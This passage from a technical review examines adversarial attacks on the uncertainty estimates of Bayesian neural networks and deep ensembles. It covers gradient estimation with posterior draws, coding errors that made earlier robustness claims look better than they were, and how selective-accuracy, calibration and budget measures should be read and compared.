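Each member's weight wₘ is its share of the total probability that the members give to class k. If one member gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01, the weights are 0.989 and 0.011, so a label attack works almost entirely on the first member. The second member is already fooled, so reducing its probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 would lower the average only from 0.455 to 0.450. Reducing the first member's probability by the same factor, from 0.9 to 0.009, would lower the average to 0.0095.

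If an attacker averages the members' losses instead of computing the loss of their average prediction, each member gets a weight of one half, and both of the changes just described raise the objective by 2.30. The attack may even favour the member that is already fooled, because a confident member's loss responds weakly to changes in its scores. The slope of −ln pₘ with respect to the true class's score has size 1 − pₘ, which is 0.1 for the first member and 0.99 for the second. The gradient of the averaged loss is therefore about ten times larger for the second member, which is already fooled, while the gradient of the loss of the average is about nine times larger for the first.

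Feng and colleagues call the averaged loss a weaker attack when the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is, because the loss of the averaged prediction never exceeds the average of the individual losses. In the example they are 0.787 and 2.355. A label attack on the averaged loss therefore raises an upper bound, and the loss of the actual prediction may not rise with it. Using the averaged loss matters less in an over-confidence attack that minimises −ln p̄(ŷ), because lowering the upper bound far enough forces the loss of the actual prediction down too. For a linear loss, such as the gap between the outputs for two fixed classes, the averaged loss and the loss of the averaged prediction have the same gradient.

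### Attacking with fresh draws of weights

Attackers usually handle randomness in a classifier by sampling it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend estimating the gradient of the expected output from several samples at each step, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Feng and colleagues used ten draws of weights per step and found no need for more.

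Ten draws are not always enough. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out when an attack computed on one set of draws succeeds against another. If the network is roughly linear near the image, the attack fails when the distance to the decision boundary along the attack direction is greater than the length of the perturbation. Sampling error turns the attack away from the best direction, which increases that distance. The variance of this error is inversely proportional to the number of draws, so more draws make a stronger attack. Their experiments confirmed this for networks with random weights, dropout or noisy inputs. Multi-step attacks need fewer draws per step because they draw again at each step.

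Däubener and Fischer also argue that no number of attack draws can restore an attack to full strength, because the network that makes the prediction is random. Their own analysis limits how much this matters. In the linear case, the attack's average effect on the gap between two classes does not depend on how many draws the user makes. With enough attack draws, it equals the effect of an attack on the exact average, and the user's draws only scatter the outcome around that value. Their measurements fit this. Under attack, a small variational network trained on pictures of clothing kept an accuracy of 35.8% with one user draw and 36.5% with 100. A dropout network on CIFAR-10 kept 42.6% and 42.8%.

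The amount of randomness in the network made more difference. A network with the same architecture as the variational one, but trained in a way that left its predictions more variable, kept 48.0% under the same attack. Some of that advantage might disappear if the attacker used more draws. Anyone comparing two random networks should therefore increase the number of attack draws until the results stop changing, which may take more draws for the noisier network.

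### Steering an average towards a target

Arce and colleagues designed algorithms for both of their attack types that need only draws from the posterior. The point attack minimises the squared distance between an average μ(x′) and a target G. The gradient of that distance is

2 (μ(x′) − G)ᵀ ∇μ(x′)

which is a product of two unknown averages. Each step of the algorithm estimates them separately:

1. Draw N₁ sets of weights, draw a label from each resulting prediction, and average g over these labels to estimate μ.
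2. Draw N₂ new sets of weights and labels, and use them to estimate ∇μ.
3. Multiply the two estimates, move the image against the result, and project it back into the budget.

In the second step, each sampled label y contributes ∇g + g · ∇ ln p(y | x′, θ). The extra term is needed because changing the image also changes each label's probability. For a classifier, μ is p̄, so an attacker could skip sampling labels and differentiate the members' probabilities directly, which removes one source of noise.

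The two sets of draws have to be independent, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the factors are uncorrelated. Suppose half of the posterior gives a class a probability of 0.8, with a slope of 1 as some pixel changes, and the other half gives it 0.2, with a slope of 3. If the target is 0.5, the average probability already equals it, so the true gradient is zero. Using a single draw for both factors gives 2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.6 half the time and 2 × (−0.3) × 3 = −1.8 the other half. These estimates average −0.6, so the attack moves the average probability away from the target. With independent draws, the estimates average to zero. Each step therefore requires N₁ + N₂ posterior draws.

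### Steering the whole distribution

The distribution attack minimises KL( q ‖ p̄ ), where q is the attacker's target distribution. Its gradient is

− E over y from q of [ E_θ ∇p(y | x′, θ) / E_θ p(y | x′, θ) ]

The ratio in brackets is again the gradient of ln p̄(y), now with the average over the entire posterior. A finite number of draws gives unbiased estimates of the numerator and denominator, but the ratio of these estimates is biased. Goda, Hironaka and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs*, analyse the same problem in experimental design and show that, under certain conditions, the bias shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of draws.

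The earlier example shows the effect. Let the posterior put equal weight on two networks, which give class y probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. The correct weight for the first network's gradient is 0.989. The plain estimate gives it less:

| Draws per step | Average weight on the first network |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.745 |
| 4 | 0.924 |
| 10 | 0.985 |
| Exact average | 0.989 |

With one network drawn per step, the attack optimizes the averaged loss, no matter how many steps it takes. Drawing ten per step nearly removes the bias here, but it would not if only one network in a hundred gave the class a substantial probability, because about nine steps in ten would include no such network. In one test problem from Goda and colleagues, the true objective peaked at about 1.05, while the objective optimized with single draws had no peak.

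Arce and colleagues remove the bias with a multi-level Monte Carlo estimator, which they adapt from Goda and colleagues. It treats the exact gradient as a rough estimate plus an endless series of corrections, one for each doubling of the number of draws. In the table, starting from one draw, the terms are 0.500, 0.245, 0.180 and so on, and they add up to 0.989. The attacker cannot compute them all, so each step samples from the series at random:

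1. Draw a class y from the target distribution.
2. Choose a level ℓ (0, 1, 2 and so on) with a probability ω that is proportional to 2^(−τℓ), and draw S₀ · 2^ℓ sets of weights.
3. At level 0, compute the plain ratio. At any higher level, compute the ratio from all the draws and subtract the mean of the two ratios computed from each half of them.
4. Divide the result by ω, so that rarely chosen levels count for more.
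5. Repeat the choice of level R times, average the results, move the image against that average, and project it back into the budget.

Splitting the draws into halves keeps the corrections small, because most of the random error in the halves also appears in the full set and cancels. The average squared size of a correction can fall by up to a factor of four per level. If the attacker subtracted the ratio from only one half, the average squared size would probably fall by at most a factor of two. Because the number of draws doubles at each level, no choice of probabilities would then keep both the variance and the expected computation finite.

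The expected number of posterior draws per step is

R · S₀ · (1 − 2^(−τ)) / (1 − 2^(−(τ−1)))

for τ above 1. At τ = 1.5, the value that Goda and colleagues used, this is 2.21 · R · S₀, or a little over twice the cost of the plain estimate with S₀ draws. The cost varies from step to step, and about one choice of level in 180 requires at least 32 · S₀ draws.

In a linear regression where the exact gradient is known, Arce and colleagues found that the estimates from both algorithms centred on the true values. They compared their algorithms with an attack that computes the gradient only once, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of removing bias. An attacker who uses only the sign of the gradient, as in the usual PGD, would also lose part of the benefit, because an unbiased estimate can still have the wrong sign more often than the right one.

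Arce and colleagues applied the point attack to deep ensembles with little change, treating the members as if they were draws from a posterior. An attacker with access to all the members can average over every one of them at each step. This makes the product in the point attack and the ratio in the distribution attack exact, so the attacker doesn't need separate sets of draws or corrections for bias. Forty steps against five members take 200 gradient computations per image, compared with 400 for Feng and colleagues' forty steps with ten draws and 800 for their two-stage attack, PGD+.

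### How faulty attacks made Bayesian networks look safe

If an attacker computes the gradient badly, the attack fails, and the accuracy that remains looks like robustness. Feng and colleagues suspected this had happened in research on Bayesian networks. They examined every paper they knew of that claimed these networks were robust, had public code, and had not already been refuted. In each case, the evidence for robustness disappeared once they corrected the code.

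The best-known claim came from Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, who prove that the members' loss gradients cancel on average in an idealised limit. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), extends the argument to infinitely wide networks. Carbone and colleagues tested the idea on 500 images with 250 posterior draws per image, and reported that networks trained on handwritten digits kept nearly all their accuracy. Feng and colleagues did not dispute the theorem, but their corrected attacks gave very different numbers:

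| Network trained on MNIST | Attack | Accuracy as reported | Accuracy after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | One step | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational | One step | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The two columns may not share a perturbation budget. Carbone and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 0.1 of its range and used 15 PGD steps, whereas Feng and colleagues name a budget of 0.3 for their own attack on these networks and used 40 steps. Some of the drop may come from a stronger attack rather than from the corrections. A case with a fixed budget suggests that the errors alone can have a large effect. Feng and colleagues found the same mistakes in code by Wicker and colleagues (2021), which gave an HMC network 40% accuracy on pictures of clothing at a budget of 0.1. Without the errors, they report around 6%.

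The code of Carbone and colleagues mistakenly averaged the members' loss gradients instead of differentiating the loss of their average prediction. Their networks also produced very large scores, and when one score is far enough above the others, computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. The attack uses the gradient's sign, which is then also zero, so the image doesn't change. To avoid this, Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 when computing the attack, then tested the altered images on the original network.

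The third fault was applying the softmax function twice. Softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities, and standard attack software applies it because ordinary networks output scores. Bayesian neural networks average probabilities, so their output has already been through a softmax. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.232. The loss then stays between 1.46 and 2.46 whatever the network predicts, while the correct loss runs from zero to infinity. Deep ensembles carry the same risk because they also average probabilities.

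The original results contained signs that the attack was failing. The HMC network's accuracy under PGD was no lower than its accuracy of about 95% on clean images, so the attack had apparently done nothing. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in a random direction reduced accuracy to 85.0%. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the gradients vanish. But a gradient attack with the same budget could have made the same random changes, so one that does less damage has failed to find the harmful changes.

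Smith and Gal (2018) had made a claim about uncertainty itself. They reported that mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout could help to detect adversarial photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found the double softmax here too, along with two faults in the test data and its handling:

- The network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, were in training mode. In that mode they use statistics of the current batch of images. Since Smith and Gal ran clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches, the statistics could reveal which group an image belonged to.
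- The code clipped the noisy comparison images to values between 0 and 1, although their scale ran to 255. This erased most of the content and made the images look alike, so the network gave them very low mutual information and accepted them.

After the corrections, rejecting the most uncertain images no longer raised accuracy on the rest, whether the system used mutual information or total uncertainty. The gradients were still shrinking during the longer attack, so Feng and colleagues built a stronger one. It first attacks the network with dropout off, then attacks the uncertainty for 40 steps with dropout on. It cut accuracy to 2% and defeated the detector. Galil and El-Yaniv's indirect attack on dropout had also worked better with dropout off, which suggests that a single fixed network can be a useful starting point for attacking a random one.

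Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. Their test code attacked one randomly drawn network instead of the average. It also used a PGD step size of at least 10,000, although the whole budget was below 1. Steps that large move each pixel between the ends of its allowed range, never to a value in between. Feng and colleagues reran the test with corrected code and the same budgets. At a budget of 0.16, accuracy under PGD was 11.38% with the original code and 4.22% with the corrected code. At 0.3, it was 3.64% and 0.04%. The original attack had already caused most of the drop in accuracy, so these errors hid much less weakness than those in the MNIST table.

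In a similar earlier dispute, Roland Zimmermann's *Comment on Adv-BNN* (2019) re-tested a method that combines Bayesian networks with adversarial training, using an attack adjusted for the network's random weights. Under this attack, the Bayesian network had no significant advantage over a better-tuned ordinary network, and it did worse under large perturbations. When Zimmermann also used the adjusted attack during training, the Bayesian network became more robust than both the ordinary network and the original Bayesian one. The weaker original attack had hidden the network's vulnerability during testing and made its training less effective.

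### Checks before believing a failed attack

Many of these errors are easy to detect. Feng and colleagues advise evaluators to check that the gradients never become zero during an attack on accuracy. The normalisation layers should be fixed, while dropout and other random parts stay on. The loss should receive probabilities or scores, whichever it takes, and the attack should target the loss of the average prediction.

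The next test is to increase the budget. If each pixel may change enough to turn any image grey, no classifier can keep its accuracy, so apparent robustness suggests that the attack is faulty. In that case, Feng and colleagues suggest removing the randomness by attacking a single network with weights drawn from the posterior, or a few fixed draws. If plain PGD still fails, they recommend AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks. Comparing the attack with random noise of the same size takes very little computation and would have revealed the problem in the MNIST results. For attacks on uncertainty, the evaluator should also save the image with the best value found so far.

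Passing such checks does not prove that the gradients are sound. Researchers often test defences that add random noise to a network against a list of five common signs that a defence only hides its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases, so a defence can pass it and still fail against a better attack.

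Later work has begun to use several attacks. In their 2025 framework paper, Arce and colleagues tested variational networks with one-step and 50-step attacks on the label, an attack that raises predictive entropy, and PGD+. An evaluation that used only the label attacks could miss a weakness in the uncertainty estimate, even if its gradients were correct.

### Attacks with partial knowledge

Everything so far assumes white-box access. An attacker without it can average over candidate models, as described earlier. The algorithms of Arce and colleagues need only one extra step for this, which is to pick a candidate model at random, according to its assumed plausibility, before each draw of weights. If the attacker can observe some of the real system's outputs, they can use them to update the plausibilities and improve the attack.

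In Arce and colleagues' tests on wine quality, the attacker did worst without access to the most predictive features. The aim was to move a wine's expected market value to 3 with a perturbation of length 0.5. An attacker who didn't know the architecture did almost as well as one with full access. The root mean square error was 0.43 for an attacker who knew only the seven most predictive features, 0.73 for one with a third of the training data, and 1.36 for one who knew only the seven least predictive features. This last attacker also did clearly worse than the others when the aim was to double both the mean and the spread of the predicted quality.

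These results provide little evidence about attacks on uncertainty alone, because a substitute model that gets the mean right already achieves part of the aim. In the simulated regression, an attacker using a substitute never raised the variance but could shift the mean about as well as one with full knowledge, up to a perturbation length of 0.3. One simulation with two inputs is weak evidence, but it suggests that uncertainty may transfer less easily between models than the prediction itself.

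Feng and colleagues did not test attackers who lack access to the posterior, and they list such attacks as an open question. They point to Bayesian networks whose priors come from publicly available pretrained models. The variational ImageNet network in the *probly* benchmark has a similar prior. If the pretrained weights are public, an attacker could compute the perturbation on the pretrained model without sampling from the posterior.

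## How the damage is measured and how families can be compared fairly

Two sound evaluations of the same attack can give different estimates of the harm it did. Some measure how far the uncertainty moved, while others measure whether the model is still less certain about its mistakes than about its correct answers. Studies of ensembles and variational networks also use different budgets and test sets, so their results are rarely directly comparable.

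### Average uncertainty against the budget

The simplest measure is the average predictive entropy or variance of the test images, plotted against the perturbation budget. This average does not show how many images would pass a confidence threshold. For example, Zeng and colleagues lowered one model's average entropy on unfamiliar images of letters from 1.22 to 0.23 nats. If every image had an entropy of 0.23, each would have a top probability of at least 0.94, and a system with a threshold of 0.9 would accept them all. If one image in ten had the ten-class maximum of 2.30 and the others had zero, the average would be the same, but the system would reject a tenth of the images. Zeng and colleagues therefore also report the rejection rate at that threshold. However, this rate does not change when an attack raises an image's confidence from 0.5 to 0.89, because both values are below the threshold.

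A plot of entropy against attack budget tests the uncertainty estimate only if the attack targets uncertainty, and many published plots come from label attacks. *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017), which proposes a more flexible variational family, contains an early example. On MNIST, a label attack cut the proposed network's accuracy almost to chance, while its entropy rose almost to the maximum. Because the attack did not try to keep entropy low, this result does not show that the uncertainty estimate would withstand an attack that did. On five classes of CIFAR-10, all the methods in the comparison were over-confident under attack.

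Work from 2026 still uses this design. Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, present a detector for adversarial images and report an average entropy of 0.23 on clean images, 1.12 under a one-step label attack and 1.45 under PGD. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) finds that image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning keep a higher entropy under PGD label attacks than conventionally trained ones. It illustrates this with an output of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for the reinforcement-learning classifier, which has an entropy of 1.09 nats, and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) for the conventional one, which has 0.11. The paper attributes the gap to small gradients that keep changing direction and slow the attack. If so, the higher entropy may partly reflect a weak attack. Neither result shows what would happen if the attacker minimised entropy directly.

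### Ordering familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The AUROC for separating unfamiliar from familiar images depends only on how the images rank by uncertainty, so lowering every uncertainty by the same amount leaves it unchanged. After an attack on the unfamiliar images, a value below 0.5 means that they receive lower uncertainty than familiar images more often than not. The AUROC also ignores whether the model classifies the familiar images correctly.

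Some related scores depend on the proportion of familiar images in the test set. Ledda and colleagues (2024) tested networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images and 800 images from classes outside the training set. For one network, an over-confidence attack on the 800 images cut the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.348. The area under the precision-recall curve for familiar images fell less, from 0.975 to 0.851, but this was still worse than a random ordering, which would score about 0.909 because ten in eleven images were familiar.

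The result also depends on which uncertainty measure is used to rank the inputs. *Investigating maximum likelihood based training of infinite mixtures for uncertainty quantification* (2020) tried to separate clean images from images altered by a label attack. With the same networks and altered images, predictive entropy gave a higher AUROC than predictive variance on both datasets. Comparing an ensemble scored by entropy with a variational network scored by variance would therefore mix the effect of the measure with any difference between the families.

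### The selective accuracy curve and its limits

An evaluator draws a selective accuracy curve by rejecting the most uncertain fraction r of the inputs and computing the accuracy on the rest, for many values of r. Feng and colleagues summarise the curve by average selective accuracy, the mean over rejection rates from 0% to 99% in steps of one percentage point. In their tests with unfamiliar images, half of the inputs are unfamiliar and the other half come from the training distribution, so about half of all predictions are wrong.

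Suppose exactly half are wrong. If the model rejects all the wrong predictions first, the accuracy on the remaining inputs is

0.5 / (1 − r) for r up to 0.5, and 1 after that

If it rejects all the correct predictions first, the accuracy is

(0.5 − r) / (1 − r) for r up to 0.5, and 0 after that

The areas under these curves are the limits of the measure:

best: 0.5 + 0.5 ln 2 = 0.847

worst: 0.5 − 0.5 ln 2 = 0.153

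Feng and colleagues give the limits as 87.5% and 12.5%. They come from drawing each curve as a straight line between r = 0 and r = 0.5, but the curves bend because fewer inputs remain as r grows. At a rejection rate of 25%, the straight lines give accuracies of 75% and 25%, while the correct values are 66.7% and 33.3%. Averaging over the 100 rejection rates instead of integrating changes the correct limits only slightly, to 84.4% and 15.6%.

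The correction matters when reading low scores. Several of the scores that Feng and colleagues report under attack lie between 15.1% and 15.5%. These are already about as low as the measure goes, even though they seem to leave some room for a stronger attack when compared with a minimum of 12.5%. At this level, gaps of a few tenths of a point between methods are weak evidence of which is more robust.

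Scores can fall slightly below 15.6% because the networks also misclassify some familiar images. If a fraction c of all predictions is correct, the limits are

best: c (1 − ln c)

worst: c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c)

An accuracy of 92.6% on the familiar half is typical of these networks on pictures of clothing. It gives a c of 0.463 and a minimum of 12.9%.

Average selective accuracy also mixes errors in the predicted labels with errors in the uncertainty ranking. For label attacks, Feng and colleagues compare a half-clean, half-attacked test set with a fully clean one, on which a good model scores nearly 100%. If an attack makes the model misclassify every altered image and leaves the uncertainties in random order, the score falls to about 50%. Only a lower score shows that the model has become more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

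### Area under the risk-coverage curve

Galil and El-Yaniv plot the same curve in reverse. Coverage is the fraction of inputs the model answers, or 1 − r, and selective risk is the error rate on those answers. The area under the curve is the average selective risk, so lower is better. For classification errors, it equals one minus the average selective accuracy, apart from differences in the grid. Because their attack keeps every predicted label, only changes in the ranking can change the area.

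The limits still depend on the model's accuracy. For the ResNet50 ensemble that Galil and El-Yaniv tested, which had an accuracy of 77.6%, the formulas above give an area between 0.027 and 0.559, and the area before any attack was 0.064. For the MobileNetV2 network they tested with Monte Carlo dropout, which had an accuracy of 71.8%, the limits are 0.044 and 0.639, and the area before any attack was 0.095. The same absolute increase, or the same multiple of the starting value, therefore means something different for each model. The two models also differ in architecture, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of the uncertainty method.

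Two risk-coverage curves can cross, and the area under each curve doesn't show where. In an attack on a VGG16 network without white-box access, raising the starting step size from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the area from 0.208 to 0.298, but the smaller step did more harm above a coverage of 0.6. A hospital that lets a model answer 80% of cases should look at the risk at that coverage, because the area gives equal weight to coverages the hospital would never use.

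### Calibration error and probability scores

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and computes

Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b of the n predictions fall in bin b. It depends on the size of the confidence scores but gives no direct information about their order. A model with 80% accuracy that reports a confidence of 0.8 for every input has zero calibration error, but its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

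Taking the absolute value also hides whether the network is over-confident or under-confident. Ledda and colleagues add a signed version, accuracy minus confidence, in which negative values mean over-confidence. Their displayed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but this order matches their description and results. An over-confidence attack moved the signed error of one initially under-confident network from 0.14 to 0.00, which is an improvement by this measure. The signed error can also reach zero when over-confidence in some bins cancels under-confidence in others.

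Calibration error is most useful for attacks that leave accuracy unchanged. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, use it to study attacks that add or remove edges in a graph whose nodes a network classifies. In their tests, an earlier under-confidence method often failed to change anything, mostly on nodes with confidence around 0.55, because a single edge could flip the label. Averaging in these failures treats them as if the model had resisted the attack, so evaluators should report how many inputs an attack left unchanged.

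Negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p̄ for the true class, and the Brier score, a squared error between the predicted probabilities and the true label, combine accuracy and confidence in one number. They can disagree with a ranking measure such as the area under the risk-coverage curve. When Galil and El-Yaniv raised the starting step of their attack on a single ResNet50 from 0.005 to 0.05, without white-box access, the area under the curve worsened from 0.437 to 0.457, while the negative log-likelihood improved from 2.615 to 2.494.

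### The uncertainty span

As a formula, the uncertainty span for an input x is

U↓(x) = min U(x + δ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

U↑(x) = max U(x + δ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

span(x) = U↑(x) − U↓(x)

An over-confidence attack estimates U↓ and an under-confidence attack estimates U↑. Ledda and colleagues average the span between the two over the test set. They also average the squared span, which gives more weight to inputs with a wide span. For example, spans of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same mean as spans of 0.1 and 0.9, but the mean square is 0.25 for the first pair and 0.41 for the second.

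An attack finds values within the true range, so the measured span is a lower bound on the true span. Among 15 CIFAR-10 networks, the smallest average span, 0.149 nats, came from a network whose architecture is known to obscure its gradients, and Ledda and colleagues marked the result as unreliable. The next smallest, 0.335 nats, came from a network with one of the highest entropies on clean images. A classifier that always gives every class the same probability would have a span of zero but be useless. Spans also grow with the number of classes, because the maximum entropy does too, from 2.30 nats for CIFAR-10 to 6.91 for ImageNet.

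The average span does not show whether an attacker can reverse a ranking. To make a wrong prediction look more certain than a correct one, the attacker needs U↑ for the correct prediction to exceed U↓ for the wrong one. If the correct prediction's uncertainty can range from 0.1 to 0.6 and the wrong one's from 0.7 to 1.2, no attack within the budget can reverse their order. If the ranges are 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, an attack can reverse it, even though each span is only 0.2 instead of 0.5.

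### A larger drop with a better ordering

The same thing can happen when an attacker lowers the predictive variance of unfamiliar images. In this made-up example, each model sees two familiar images, which stay unchanged, and two unfamiliar ones:

| Model | Familiar | Unfamiliar, before | Unfamiliar, after | Average drop | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.395 | 1.00 |
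| B | 0.04, 0.06 | 0.08, 0.10 | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.25 |

Before the attack, both models give the two unfamiliar images higher variance than the two familiar ones. After the attack, model A still does, but model B ranks only one of the four familiar-unfamiliar pairs correctly. If each system accepts the two images with the lowest variance, A accepts the two familiar ones and B accepts one of each. A plot of average variance would nevertheless make A look more fragile, because A loses 88% of its variance on the unfamiliar images and B loses 56%.

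Model A's ordering does not protect every system that uses it, because the outcome also depends on the threshold. On clean images, any threshold between 0.02 and 0.40 separates the two groups perfectly. An operator who chose 0.20 would accept both attacked images, while one who chose 0.03 would reject both. Evaluators therefore need to report the ordering, the absolute shift and the outcome at a threshold fixed before the attack.

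### Converting budgets

An L-infinity budget of ε allows an L2 change of up to ε times the square root of the number of pixel values. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows an L2 change of up to 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the same image changes each pixel by only 0.018. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, because the L2 budget also lets the attacker change a single pixel by 0.5, which the L-infinity budget forbids.

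The table converts the L-infinity budgets of several studies, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1 and ImageNet inputs of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Study | Images | Budget per pixel value | Largest L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 8.40 |
| Feng and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 2.80 |
| Feng and colleagues; Ledda and colleagues (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
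| Zeng and colleagues | NotMNIST (letters) | 0.1 | 2.80 |
| Zeng and colleagues | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.89 |
| Ledda and colleagues (2024) | ImageNet | 4/255 | 6.09 |
| Galil and El-Yaniv (white-box) | ImageNet | 0.005 | 1.94 |

Converting every budget to L2 does not make the studies comparable either. Galil and El-Yaniv's largest white-box budget changes each pixel value by less than a sixth as much as the CIFAR-10 budget, but it has a greater L2 length because the image has more pixels.

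Anyone comparing the L2 budgets of Arce and colleagues with the L-infinity budgets in the table also needs to check the pixel scale. Galil and El-Yaniv state that their pixel values run from 0 to 1, but many programs first standardise images by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, which is about 0.31 for MNIST. An L2 budget of 0.5 in standardised MNIST units is about 0.15 on the original scale.

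An attack may not use its whole budget. Galil and El-Yaniv's method shrinks the step whenever the label would change, so they also report the average step used. With a starting step of 0.05, the average was 0.021 for ResNet50 and 0.029 for EfficientNetB0, another image classifier. Plotting damage against the starting step would therefore compare perturbations of different sizes.

### A protocol for comparing the two families

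A fair test would use the same architecture and training set for both families, and match their accuracy and average entropy on clean images as closely as possible. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a constant before the softmax, can bring the entropies closer together. The evaluator should choose the constant on clean data and then attack the rescaled model. Either both families should have adversarial training or neither should. *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows* excluded deep ensembles from its adversarial tests because the original method includes adversarial training. Galil and El-Yaniv left it out of their ensembles to avoid favouring them.

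At least one version of the test should score all families with the same number of members, because the maximum predictive variance, like the maximum mutual information, depends on that number. With M members and K classes, predictive variance cannot exceed 1 − 1/M, or 1 − 1/K if there are fewer classes than members. For ten classes, the maximum is 0.8 with five members and 0.9 with 100. Since users of variational networks often average many draws, the evaluator could add a second test with each family's usual number.

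The attacks should run in both directions, with the same losses, the same budgets and enough steps for the results to stop changing. The evaluator should score a variational network on fresh draws of weights, because an attack may fit the draws it used and look stronger than it would in practice. Feng and colleagues used 100 draws for scoring. A deep ensemble has no fresh draws, so the evaluator can also store a fixed set of variational draws and attack those to see how much this difference matters.

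Each family should be tested at several attack budgets, with several independently trained models at each budget. Feng and colleagues found that at their largest budgets every network lost nearly all its accuracy, whatever the training settings. At smaller budgets, accuracy under attack varied substantially with the random seed and the settings. They measured accuracy, not uncertainty, but comparisons of uncertainty estimates could have the same problem. A large budget may make both families fail almost completely, and a difference at a small budget may come from chance in a single training run. For deep ensembles, several complete ensembles must be trained, because the members of one ensemble count as a single model.

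## Results of attacks on variational and other Bayesian networks

Early tests of Bayesian networks under attack gave encouraging results. In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) attacked four kinds of network trained on MNIST digits. Two were variational: a mean-field network and one that fits a Gaussian to each weight matrix as a whole. The third used Monte Carlo dropout, and the fourth used probabilistic backpropagation, which updates a Gaussian over the weights as each training example arrives. They used a one-step label attack on the loss of the prediction averaged over 100 draws of the weights. As the attack budget grew, accuracy fell quickly, while predictive entropy and mutual information rose. Images made to fool a separate, ordinary network had the same effect. Rawat and colleagues concluded that Bayesian networks could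 help to detect adversarial images.

Their attack took a single step and aimed only at a wrong label, not at keeping uncertainty low. Later results from Feng and colleagues show that the number of steps matters. They mixed clean digits with an equal number of attacked ones and rejected images by predictive entropy. A one-step label attack on a mean-field network left only 2.6% of the attacked digits correctly classified, yet average selective accuracy was 75.0%. A random ordering would give about 51%, so the errors still tended to have higher entropy than the correct predictions. After 40 steps with the same aim and budget, average selective accuracy was 35.3%, well below random, so entropy no longer helped identify errors even though the attack did not target it.

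Random noise raised the networks' uncertainty in a similar way to adversarial images, so Rawat and colleagues suggested that the networks treat adversarial images as lying far from the training data. This explanation does not fit some of their own results, in which the network trained by probabilistic backpropagation was highly confident about two kinds of synthetic noise that look nothing like digits.

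### A small variational network on digits and letters

Arce and colleagues attacked the entropy directly. Their variational network had two hidden layers of ten units each, about 8,000 weights in total, and used a low-rank Gaussian as its variational family. They trained it on MNIST and used notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J, as the unfamiliar inputs. On clean images, the entropy was low for digits and higher for letters. They tried to remove this difference by raising the entropy of digits and lowering the entropy of letters, using attacks with L2 budgets of up to 0.5.

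Raising the digits' entropy worked better than lowering the letters' entropy. At a budget of 0.5, the digits' entropy rose so far that it was almost useless for telling digits from letters. The letters' entropy fell more gradually as the budget grew, although at 0.5 this attack also removed most of the difference between the two groups. Both the point attack and the distribution attack showed this pattern, but the distribution attack worked better on digits.

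Arce and colleagues then simulated selective prediction on equal numbers of digits and letters, keeping the images with the lowest entropy. The network has no class for letters, so accuracy is high only if the system keeps mostly digits. The system kept mostly digits when the images were clean, but under attack its accuracy fell sharply at every threshold. Some of this fall may come from misclassified digits, because an attack that pushes a digit towards equal class probabilities can also change its most likely class.

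A network this small passes every image through ten numbers in its first hidden layer, and larger networks may behave differently. The later framework paper by Arce and colleagues tested a variational convolutional network on MNIST with a larger L2 budget of 2. These are the results for the version without any defence:

| Attack | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 0.12 |
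| Raise entropy | 89% | 0.41 |
| Label attack, 50 steps | 6% | 16.33 |
| Label attack, 25 steps, then raise entropy, 25 steps | 53% | 3.02 |

The entropy attack lowered accuracy by only seven points. It also seems to have raised the entropy less than the attack on the small network did. An image with equal probabilities for all ten classes has a negative log-likelihood of 2.30, and no image can have one below zero, so the average of 0.41 means that at most 18% of the images reached equal probabilities. Up to 59% could have reached an even split between two classes, which would still be enough for many systems to reject them. It is unclear whether the convolutional network was more resistant or the attack was weaker. The gradient of the entropy is close to zero when a prediction is very confident, so an attack that follows it directly can stall on clean digits.

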